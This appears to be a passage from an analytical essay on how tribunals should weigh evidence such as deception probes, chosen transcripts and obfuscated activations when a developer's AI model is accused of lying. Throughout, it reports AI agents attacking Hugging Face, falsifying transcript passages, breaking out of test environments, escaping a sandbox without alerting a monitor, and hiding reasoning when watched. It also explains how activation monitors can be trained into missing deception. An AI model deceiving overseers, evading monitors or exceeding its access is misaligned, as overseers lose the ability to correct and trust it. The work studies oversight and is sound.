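| Familiar kind of lie (Goyal and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.05 | 19 |
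| First insider-trading scenario (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*) | 0.87 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| Second insider-trading scenario (same paper) | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| New kinds of lie, average (Goyal and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

The drop in AUROC looks moderate, but it removes nearly all the value of a clear reading. The true figures could be even worse. By the same conversion, Gao's probe should have caught around 64 per cent of the cases in which the agent obeyed, but it caught none, partly because Gao's 5 per cent limit covered ten attempts at each task and so required a stricter threshold.

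There is also evidence that developers can fix much of this. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became fragile when the data changed, but that adding varied writing styles to the training data raised their AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from that data. An AUROC of 0.98 converts to an LR of about 9. Probes trained directly on the insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios also scored well, between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information and the original probes had learned the wrong pattern.

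However, a new kind of lie is a bigger change than a new writing style, and training the probe on more of the familiar lies may not help. In most of the tests by Goyal and colleagues, doing so made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. A tribunal should therefore ask how often the probe misses lies like the one alleged, told by the same model in a similar setting, and give little weight to a figure from any other test.

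### Whether a reading adds anything to the transcript

A fact-finder who has already read the transcript needs to know how much the internal evidence adds. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this for three tools that read activations, including the text-generating kind that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

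The researchers then gave another AI model the transcripts and asked it to predict, with and without the tools, which edits would change the behaviour. Across 1,294 predictions about the Gemma model, access to a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with other predictor models and with a second target model. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

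If a tool repeats what the transcript already shows, its reading has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for someone who has read the transcript, and counting both would count the same evidence twice. CHIVE didn't test deception probes, and most of the behaviours it covered were simple, such as coding mistakes. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into models. The inspectors can't tell a lie from a mistake by reading the transcript, so a probe could in principle add a great deal.

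The result bears more directly on explanations of why a model acted. A developer might say that its model broke a rule because it believed it had permission. That explanation is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed without that belief. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what anyone could see in the transcript. A tribunal could require the same of a developer's report.

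### Registering the test in advance

Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers pre-register their studies, which means committing to an analysis before seeing the results. Psychologists took up this practice after many of their published findings failed to replicate. A developer could deposit its probe, layer, threshold, test set and reporting rule with a regulator before running anything on the disputed activations. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for deciding whether to deploy AI systems. Evaluators would apply criteria declared in advance and report their disagreements.

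Registration would fix m, the number of tries, and prevent the developer from moving the threshold or trying another probe after a flag. If the developer would otherwise have made 20 undisclosed, independent tries, registration alone would raise the LR from 1.6 to 19. But a developer that already holds the activations can test probes privately and register one that raises no flag, so registration is most convincing if it happens before the inspection.

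Registering a test in advance doesn't guarantee that the test is good. Gao fixed the thresholds before the final test, but the false alarm rate was still nearly twice the intended 10 per cent. Advance rules did prevent a misleading claim in another of Gao's experiments, which had only 23 independent innocent examples, too few to certify even a 10 per cent threshold. The rules required the system to set no threshold, so Gao didn't present the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. Registration also doesn't solve problems caused by poor labels, the developer's choice of transcripts or a model whose internal states cause the probe to give wrong results.

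Registration also does not show that the probe works on the lie in dispute. Suppose the fact-finder thinks the alleged lie is equally likely to be a familiar kind, which the probe misses at a rate of 0.05, or a new kind, which it misses at a rate of 0.85. The average miss rate is 0.45, so a clear reading from a single registered probe has a likelihood ratio (LR) of only 2.1. If the developer made five undisclosed, independent tries, the LR would be 1.6. If the developer made those five tries but showed that the probes work on this kind of lie, the LR would be 4.4. With a single registered probe shown to work on this kind of lie, it would be 19.

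## What changes when the developer chooses the traces?

A negative result from a registered probe with proven error rates can still be worthless if the developer chooses which runs to test. Even a perfect probe will find nothing in runs where the model behaved well, and the tribunal will learn nothing about the other runs. The same problem arises if the developer chooses which of the model's written reasoning and tool calls the tribunal sees.

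### Ten clean traces

Suppose that in the inspectors' case the developer submits ten traces from the inspection. None contains a warning sign, such as a note about what the inspectors must not find out. Suppose also that 30 per cent of traces would carry a warning sign if the model was lying, and 2 per cent if it was only mistaken, since an innocent model sometimes writes things that look suspicious. If someone drew the ten traces at random, and warning signs appear independently of each other, then

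LR = 0.98¹⁰ / 0.70¹⁰ = 0.817 / 0.028 ≈ 29

This makes ten clean traces stronger evidence than the probe's clear reading, which has an LR of 19. But a developer that can search a large archive will find ten clean traces whether or not the model lied. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and so is the LR. The tribunal would read the same ten documents however they were chosen, so the selection rule is part of the evidence, and nobody can work out an LR without it.

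Choosing the traces can matter even when the developer has only a small archive. The table shows how much weight ten clean traces deserve if the developer had a few more and could leave out the worst.

| Traces the developer had | Chance of ten clean ones if it complied | Chance if it breached | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 29 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
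| 15 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

Selection by the accuser has the opposite effect. If the inspectors read 100 traces and submitted the ten most suspicious, and those ten were clean, all 100 must have been clean. That would happen about 13 per cent of the time if the model was mistaken and practically never if it was lying, so the ten traces would be close to conclusive evidence that it was mistaken.

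Often the fact-finder won't know how the developer chose the traces. A freely chosen set of clean traces is a kind of truth-independent report, so the discount formula applies. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the developer chose freely and an 80 per cent chance that it drew at random, the LR is 0.854 / 0.223, or about 3.8. A longer perfect record is weaker evidence, as with the probe's 100 clear readings. If the developer submitted 100 clean traces, the LR would fall to about 1.5.

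Random selection works badly when warning signs are rare. If only 1 trace in 100 shows a warning sign after a breach, and none does without a breach, ten clean traces drawn at random have an LR of 1.1. Reaching an LR of 20 would take about 300 clean traces. If a breach left signs in only a handful of runs, someone has to search the whole archive, and the fact-finder needs to know how complete the search was.

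### Why silence can count as bad news

A fact-finder can also draw conclusions from what a developer leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models buyers who expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost and can't lie, but may stay silent. Sellers of the best goods will offer proof, because buyers would otherwise group them with everyone else. Buyers then know that a silent seller doesn't have the best goods and offer less, which gives sellers of the second-best goods a reason to offer proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers of the worst goods gain nothing by disclosing.

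In the inspectors' case, the theory means a refusal can be as informative as a flagged reading. If everyone knows the developer ran its probe on a disputed run but won't release the result, the fact-finder should assume the probe flagged the run. The LR of that silence is 0.05 / 0.95, or 19 to 1 in favour of breach. Courts call the legal version of this reasoning an adverse inference.

The inference from silence depends on knowing that the evidence exists. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recounts, a 1985 paper by Dye found that unravelling stops when the other side can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to disclose. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer never ran the probe on that run, the probability of silence is 0.525 if the developer complied and 0.975 if it breached. The LR is then 0.54,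 not quite two to one in favour of breach. If the chance is 90 per cent, the LR is 0.91 and silence is very weak evidence of breach. A public log of which runs exist and which tests the developer ran on them would restore most of the inference, even without the results.

A compliant developer may also withhold a trace because it would reveal how the company trains its models, so a fact-finder who treats every such refusal as an admission of guilt will sometimes be wrong.

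Ying Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) provides the closest model to trace selection. A sender holds a large set of genuine observations and can drop any of them but can't invent new ones. The receiver knows that some may be missing but doesn't know how many there were originally. The sender's best strategy is to submit a set that looks like the complete data of someone with a better case.

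In the inspectors' case, a careful developer in breach therefore wouldn't submit only clean traces. If it had 1,000 traces, 300 of them with warning signs, it could submit the 700 clean ones and 14 of the others. About 2 per cent of those 714 traces would have warning signs, and the set would look exactly like the full archive of a compliant developer that had made 714 runs. Checking each trace for authenticity wouldn't expose this, but knowing that there had been 1,000 runs would. In Ying Gao's model, too, as uncertainty about the size of the dataset disappears, the receiver's conclusions approach those of someone who has seen all the data. While that uncertainty lasts, it harms honest senders, particularly those with little data, because the receiver doubts them even when they disclose everything.

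A simpler way to select traces is to choose the dates they cover. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies hedge funds that trade privately before opening to outside investors. A fund's manager can't delete individual bad weeks from its record, but can choose when the published record begins. Because investors don't know when trading started, even a long published record leaves some suspicion that a longer one would look worse. An AI developer that hands over every trace from a period it has chosen raises the same suspicion, unless someone else can confirm when the relevant activity began and ended.

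A tribunal can't count on detecting afterwards that a developer chose favourable traces. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem with automated decisions. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, and leave out that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both explanations can be true. The study found that an auditor could rarely tell cherry-picked explanations from ordinary ones, even with full access to the procedure that generated them, because honest choices of method already produced so much variation. It recommends fixing the procedure in advance over trying to detect abuse later. Traces differ from these explanations, but an auditor who sees only the traces the developer chose has even less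 information.

### Why it matters that one side holds the traces

Courts have long relied on evidence selected by the parties, and this arguably does little harm. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and naively treats the evidence as a random sample, although each litigant has picked what helps its case. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants produce evidence.

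*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example of how two biased selections can cancel out. One fifth of all observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One side wants the decision-maker to settle on a high number and the other wants a low one. If each side has ten observations in these proportions, the first will show its two 9s and the second its eight 4s, and the average of the ten values shown is 5.

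The result depends on whether each side can replace the observations it withholds. This version assumes it cannot. If each side could instead fill half of the record with its favourite observations, the average would be 6.5. Cao and Sun also cite experiments in which people corrected too little for selection, so a real tribunal may behave more like the naive jury than like the suspicious buyers in Milgrom's model.

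An adversarial hearing can correct for selection only if the accuser can search the same archive as the developer. Without the second side's 4s, the record in the example would be two 9s, and the decision-maker would settle on 9. The inspectors have transcripts of their own conversations with the model, but the developer holds all the written reasoning and activations. Hugging Face was in a similar position to the inspectors after the July attack.

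A compliant developer also has reasons to give up control over selection. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) examines policy proposals, where one side picks a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it, often without being able to judge it. In one example, the proposer picks from eight policies and the responder can evaluate the choice only a quarter of the time. The proposer offers something that benefits both sides in about 84 per cent of cases, yet a responder who can't evaluate the offer accepts it only about 17 per cent of the time. If the policy were picked at random instead, the proposer's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

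A compliant developer will probably gain by letting the inspectors draw the traces at random. If they draw ten, there is an 82 per cent chance that all will be clean, which would give a likelihood ratio (LR) of 29 in favour of compliance. There is a 17 per cent chance that exactly one will contain a warning sign, but the LR would still be about 1.4, compared with 1 for ten clean traces chosen by the developer. Two or more warning signs would count heavily against the developer, but the chance of that is under 2 per cent.

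### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The fullest public example of trace selection is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their findings and the terms on which they worked. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

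OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in a template METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the cybersecurity test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from the template: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

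OpenAI gave reasons for both dates. An agent gained administrator access to an internal software server on the first, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support the end date. This period suits a study of the attack but is too narrow for a study of the company. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents leaving each other notes on that server from May, and a security alert on 27 June that staff traced to a cybersecurity test, which they allowed to continue. The outside investigation didn't examine how well the safeguards or OpenAI's response had worked, although California's lawsuit depends partly on that response.

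OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. It had assembled these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it hadn't picked them to look innocent, but nobody knew how much they left out. On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider collection that would let them find out. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data, saying the rest would take substantial extra time to reconstruct, and the investigators agreed on condition that they could describe the gap.

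The agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and the investigators used a copy of it to measure how much of the board's activity their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. These overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test, they matched 99 of 100 messages to agents in the new set. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they concluded that the new set covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the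 board.

Suppose a breach would leave one decisive trace, equally likely to be anywhere in the relevant record, and that investigators would recognise it. Finding nothing after searching 30 per cent of the record has an LR of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, while finding nothing after searching 90 per cent has an LR of 10. Investigators could tell these two situations apart using the message board, which listed activity whether or not OpenAI had handed over the matching transcript. The check was imperfect because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, and the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered it, though they thought this unlikely.

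The wider set also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained passages the agents had falsified, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The record may therefore be inaccurate even when a developer hands over everything it has.

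Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers as well. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

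OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The investigators marked paraphrases and many of the cuts, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

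Critics objected to most of these terms. They said the team was too small, the scope was too narrow, and a company that can redact a report and refuse the next visit has too much influence for the report to be independent. Some wanted investigators with the powers of the US agency that examines plane crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to fill gaps, and that the result was much better than the company's account alone.

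The strength of these objections depends on the finding. The report's main conclusions are that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Both are damaging to OpenAI, so its control over the terms gives no reason to doubt them. The objections are much stronger against reassuring conclusions, such as the finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their scans can't rule out clearer examples. Visible redactions are less of a problem than invisible selection, because the reader knows that something is missing.

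Future agreements could follow the same logic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside assessors who work inside AI companies. It suggests an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the visit. The public would then know that findings existed, which it must know before it can infer anything from the developer's silence. The paper also warns that people may take participation alone as a sign that a company's practices are adequate.

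### The transcripts Anthropic missed

A developer can also leave out important traces without choosing to. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that this scan, which relied on AI agents to search, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

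Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid these transcripts, and it published the mistake itself. The search left them out of the pool before anyone had judged them, so a more accurate test for misconduct would have made no difference. As at OpenAI, the gap was discovered because outsiders were going to look at the data, and in Anthropic's case it was discovered before they had read any of it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July scan, and a random sample could not have replaced it, because the four incidents involved only seven runs. But finding all four known incidents is a weak test, because a search that missed half of all incidents would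 still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider scan. The review also relied on Claude, and Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives outsiders more freedom to investigate than OpenAI's did. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The transcripts from other periods are particularly valuable because they let METR check where the relevant record begins and ends instead of accepting Anthropic's definition of it.

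## How far does the possibility of obfuscated activations reduce the weight?

Registering a test in advance and drawing traces at random limit what the developer can do with the probe and the records, but neither helps if the model itself has changed. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Neural Chameleons* (2025) that training can cause monitors of a model's activations to miss what they normally catch. Obfuscated activations are internal states in which a monitor can no longer detect what it normally would. If the model in the inspectors' case has them, it could have lied without the probe detecting anything.

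### The adjusted miss rate

The developer measured its probe's miss rate, β, on lies told by models with ordinary activations, so β is the wrong miss rate for a model with obfuscated activations. More tests of the same kind won't correct this. A probe that catches 59 lies out of 59 probably has a low miss rate on ordinary models, but that result is no evidence that the accused model is ordinary.

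Let o be the probability that the model's activations are obfuscated, given breach, and let β′ be the probe's miss rate on an obfuscated model. The miss rate that belongs in the LR is an average of the two:

adjusted miss rate = (1 − o)β + oβ′

Suppose the fact-finder puts o at 0.3 and β′ at 0.9, figures chosen here only for illustration. The adjusted miss rate is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305, so for a clear reading

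LR = 0.95 / 0.305 ≈ 3.1

A fact-finder who started at even odds would end at 76 per cent confidence in compliance instead of 95 per cent. The probe would miss 305 of every 1,000 breaches, and 270 of those 305 would involve obfuscated models. Improving the probe on ordinary models would therefore achieve very little. Even if it caught every lie by an ordinary model, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 3.5.

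This discount can apply alongside the earlier ones, but the fact-finder shouldn't multiply them. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of a truth-independent report, the LR is 0.96 / 0.444, or about 2.2. Multiplying the separate discounts would give about 0.66, which would wrongly turn a clear report into evidence of breach. It would count some cases twice, because a developer that would have reported a clear reading anyway gains nothing from obfuscation. Similarly, if the fact-finder already doubts that the probe works on this kind of lie and has set β at 0.45, obfuscation lowers the LR only from 2.1 to 1.6.

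### Why a flagged reading keeps more of its value

At face value, a flagged reading favours breach by 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05). If o is 0.3, the probability of a flag given breach falls to 0.695, and the reading still favours breach by about 14 to 1.

In both calculations, obfuscation turns 25.5 per cent of breaches from flagged readings into clear ones. This raises the share of breaches with clear readings from 5 to 30.5 per cent, about six times as many, but lowers the share with flagged readings by only about a quarter, from 95 to 69.5 per cent. Obfuscation can explain why a lying model didn't set off the probe, but it gives no reason for an honest model to set it off.

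| Probability of obfuscation given breach (o) | Clear reading favours compliance by | Flagged reading favours breach by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |

The asymmetry depends on the probe being accurate to begin with. If the false alarm and miss rates were both 0.3, each kind of reading would start at 2.3 to 1. With o at 0.3, the clear reading would fall to 1.5 and the flagged reading to 1.7, leaving little difference between them.

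The weight of a flagged reading also depends on the false alarm rate, α, staying the same. Training that changes a model's activations could make the probe flag honest answers more often, and a flagged reading is as sensitive to α as a clear reading is to β. If α were really 0.15 for this model, the flagged reading would favour breach by only 4.6 to 1. An accused developer may well make this argument about a flag that counts against it. It should then have to provide a false alarm rate measured on the same model, since it has the access to measure one.

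### Does a laboratory demonstration matter to this case?

The developer can correctly reply that an experiment designed to produce obfuscation shows only that it is possible. Nobody appears to have measured how often commercial models have obfuscated activations, so a fact-finder who put o at 0.3 solely because of a laboratory result would be guessing.

However, even a small o has a large effect. An o of 0.05 nearly halves the LR of a clear reading, and the LR stays above 15 only if o is below about 0.016. The objection is a good reason not to dismiss the probe entirely, but it doesn't justify using the face-value LR of 19.

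Some evidence about β′ favours the developer. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that tools which read activations can access knowledge a model doesn't express, and reports early results suggesting that these tools hold up well under adversarial pressure. If the probe missed only 30 per cent of lies by an obfuscated model, the LR with o at 0.3 would be 7.6. The paper's optimism is provisional, since it also calls for more research and for more openness about how laboratories detect and reduce deception, both in training and in use.

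The objection also often involves treating o as the share of all models that are obfuscated, when it is the share among models that committed the breach. Suppose 100 models tend to lie, and training against a deception probe stops 80 of them from lying but leaves the other 20 lying in ways the probe misses. Only a fifth of all the models are obfuscated, but every model that still lies is, so o is 1 and a clear reading provides almost no evidence of compliance. The developer should get credit for the 80 successes in the prior odds, where they make compliance four times as probable as breach, but not again through the probe.

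### What should raise or lower o

The most important fact is therefore whether the developer used monitor scores in training. Researchers know more about this problem in written reasoning than in activations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) warns that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning puts pressure on the model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. Training on probe scores could plausibly have the same effect on activations. Choosing which version of a model to release by its probe score creates a weaker form of the same pressure, because it favours versions that the probe classifies as honest, whether or not they are.

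A developer has a good argument for a lower o when it uses a probe that it kept entirely out of training and release decisions. The argument isn't conclusive, because a change in activations that defeats one probe may defeat others. An outsider's tests of the same model may fail for the same reason.

The probe's result can't settle this, so the tribunal needs the training records. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will receive relevant training data, records of training interventions and access to monitoring systems. It will assess, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's safeguards and whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Such an assessment could justify a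 lower o even if it didn't cover the disputed run. If a developer has such records and refuses to produce them, the refusal should raise o.

Direct testing on the accused model can be even more informative. Suppose documents or server logs show that the same model lied on another occasion, and the probe then reads the activations from that run. If the probe flags the known lie, o falls from 0.3 to about 0.04 and the LR of the original clear reading rises from 3.1 to 11. If the probe misses it, o rises to about 0.89 and the LR drops to 1.2. A single example can change the estimates this much because the probe would miss a known lie only 5 per cent of the time in an ordinary model, but 90 per cent of the time in an obfuscated one.

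The calculation assumes that the known lie resembles the disputed one and that any obfuscation would cover both. Lies the model told unprompted are more useful for this purpose than lies the developer instructed it to tell. The falsified passages that outside investigators found in OpenAI's transcripts would be promising material if OpenAI kept the weights of the model that wrote them.

More care is needed when a clear reading conflicts with suspicious conduct. Conduct that only makes a lie more probable, such as false answers that all benefited the developer, belongs in the prior odds. Conduct should raise o when it suggests concealment in particular, for example if the model behaves differently when told about a monitor.

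OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its written reasoning in 60.9 per cent of one set of tests, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. OpenAI said this didn't mean that the model routinely deceives users, and that Astra had produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The drop could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that monitors caught less of its misbehaviour. The results on written reasoning are a reason to check whether Astra's activations are obfuscated, but they don't show that they are.

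Model size also matters, though it isn't obvious which side it helps. A developer can say that an effect demonstrated in a small model may not occur in its much larger one, but a probe's low miss rate may not carry over to the larger model either. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an activation monitor meant to detect deliberate underperformance, the monitor was less accurate on the larger of two models, even on simple tasks, and the institute hadn't yet worked out why. Without tests on the accused model, uncertainty about the effect of size should make the fact-finder less confident in both β and o.

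### Deliberate obfuscation and side effects of training

A developer could obfuscate a model's activations deliberately, to defeat a regulator's probes, or accidentally, by using probe scores to try to make the model more truthful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives a related example for written reasoning, citing an Anthropic document on training pressure that could make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors. It suggests that outside evaluators test whether such reasoning still reliably indicates harmful behaviour.

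The cause of the obfuscation doesn't change the LR of a clear reading, because if the probe misses 90 per cent of an obfuscated model's lies, it does so whatever the developer intended. But the cause can change the prior odds. A developer with something to hide is much more likely to obfuscate on purpose than one without, so proof of a deliberate attempt is evidence of breach, like the deleted probe records in the earlier example. Proof of an accident usually isn't evidence of breach, and when it isn't, the fact-finder should raise o and leave the prior odds unchanged.

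The possibility of accidental obfuscation weakens even an innocent developer's evidence. The developer's model may have made an honest mistake, and a reading that shows no deception may be correct, but the tribunal cannot distinguish that reading from one produced by a lying model with obfuscated activations. The developer can avoid much of this problem by recording how it uses monitors in training and keeping some only for testing.

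### How far laboratories and governments relied on monitoring in late 2026

Official and laboratory statements from late 2026 give little reason to assume that o is close to zero, although most of their evidence concerns written reasoning and actions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a study, published in May and based partly on 25 expert interviews, that sets out how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had used AISI's own tests to report, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

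*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes. It also describes a test in which AISI asked models to escape from a weak simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

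AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused. Part of the increase may also reflect greater skill at escaping. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But the results suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a miss rate it measured on last year's model.

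Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of a model's thinking goes unwritten, which makes it more urgent to improve and test tools that inspect activations. This trend makes interpretability evidence more necessary but not more accurate. It also weakens a check on that evidence, because a fact-finder is less likely to notice when what the model wrote contradicts an activation reading that shows no problem.

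Other assessments are similarly cautious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compliance with AI rules, classes activation monitoring as still at the research stage. Davies and Bearman add that developers' disclosures about monitoring rest mainly on private tests, which outsiders can hardly repeat.

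OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection intended to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. A developer that doesn't trust one monitor to contain its model has a weak case for asking a tribunal to trust one probe. But a monitor must be much more reliable to contain a model than to contribute to a verdict. A safeguard that missed 30 per cent of dangerous acts would be unacceptable on its own, but if a probe with that miss rate finds no breach, the odds of compliance still triple. That would change the result of a civil case in which the other evidence made breach twice as probable as compliance.

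## How should a developer's findings against itself be weighed?

Developers sometimes publish findings against themselves. The earlier discounts on a developer's evidence exist because it has reasons to report that its model did nothing wrong, and those reasons don't apply when it reports the opposite.

Suppose, in the inspectors' case, there is again a 20 per cent chance that the developer would report a clear reading whatever the truth, but it reports a flagged one. The probability of a flagged report is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 from a compliant developer and 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 from a developer in breach. The report therefore favours breach by 19 to 1, the same as if the developer always reported the true reading. A clear report from the same developer would favour compliance by only 4 to 1. If developers in breach are more likely to hide a flagged reading, so that r₁ is 0.4 while r₀ stays at 0.2,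 the flagged report still favours breach by about 14 to 1.

This assumes that nobody reports a flag the probe didn't raise. If the developer had a 5 per cent chance of reporting a flag regardless of the truth, the figure would fall from 19 to 8.7. That chance should normally be much smaller, because a compliant developer rarely gains by accusing itself.

A developer can also be sincere and wrong. If a finding goes against the developer's interests, that is a reason not to discount it for bias, but it doesn't make the method more accurate. A flag from a poor probe is weak evidence even when the developer would have preferred to hide it.

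### When an admission serves its author

A developer may concede a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one. Suppose the fact-finder initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the model made only honest mistakes, a 25 per cent chance that it told one minor lie and a 25 per cent chance that it lied throughout the inspection. The developer then admits that the model told one minor lie. Suppose the developer would make this admission 2 per cent of the time if the model had been honest, 60 per cent if the model had told one minor lie and 50 per cent if the model had lied throughout.

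The admission favours some lying over none by 27.5 to 1, but it favours a single lie over lying throughout by only 1.2 to 1. It raises the probability that the model lied throughout from 25 to 44 per cent. A fact-finder who accepted the whole statement because it was an admission would badly misjudge how likely it is that the model lied throughout.

A developer may also disclose an embarrassing fact because it would come out anyway. This hardly weakens the admission, since the prospect of exposure gives nobody a reason to confess to something false, but it does make the disclosure weaker evidence that the developer's other statements can be trusted. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is biased and would report a clear reading on the main charge regardless, and that an unbiased developer would disclose an embarrassing fact 95 per cent of the time. If a biased developer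 would disclose it only 10 per cent of the time, the disclosure lowers the chance of bias to under 3 per cent and raises the LR of the clear reading from 4.0 to about 13. If exposure is so likely that a biased developer would disclose it 90 per cent of the time, the LR rises only to 4.1.

A developer also has a reason to admit small faults if it expects a reputation for candour to make people believe it on large matters. A fact-finder therefore shouldn't treat such admissions as proof that the developer is generally honest.

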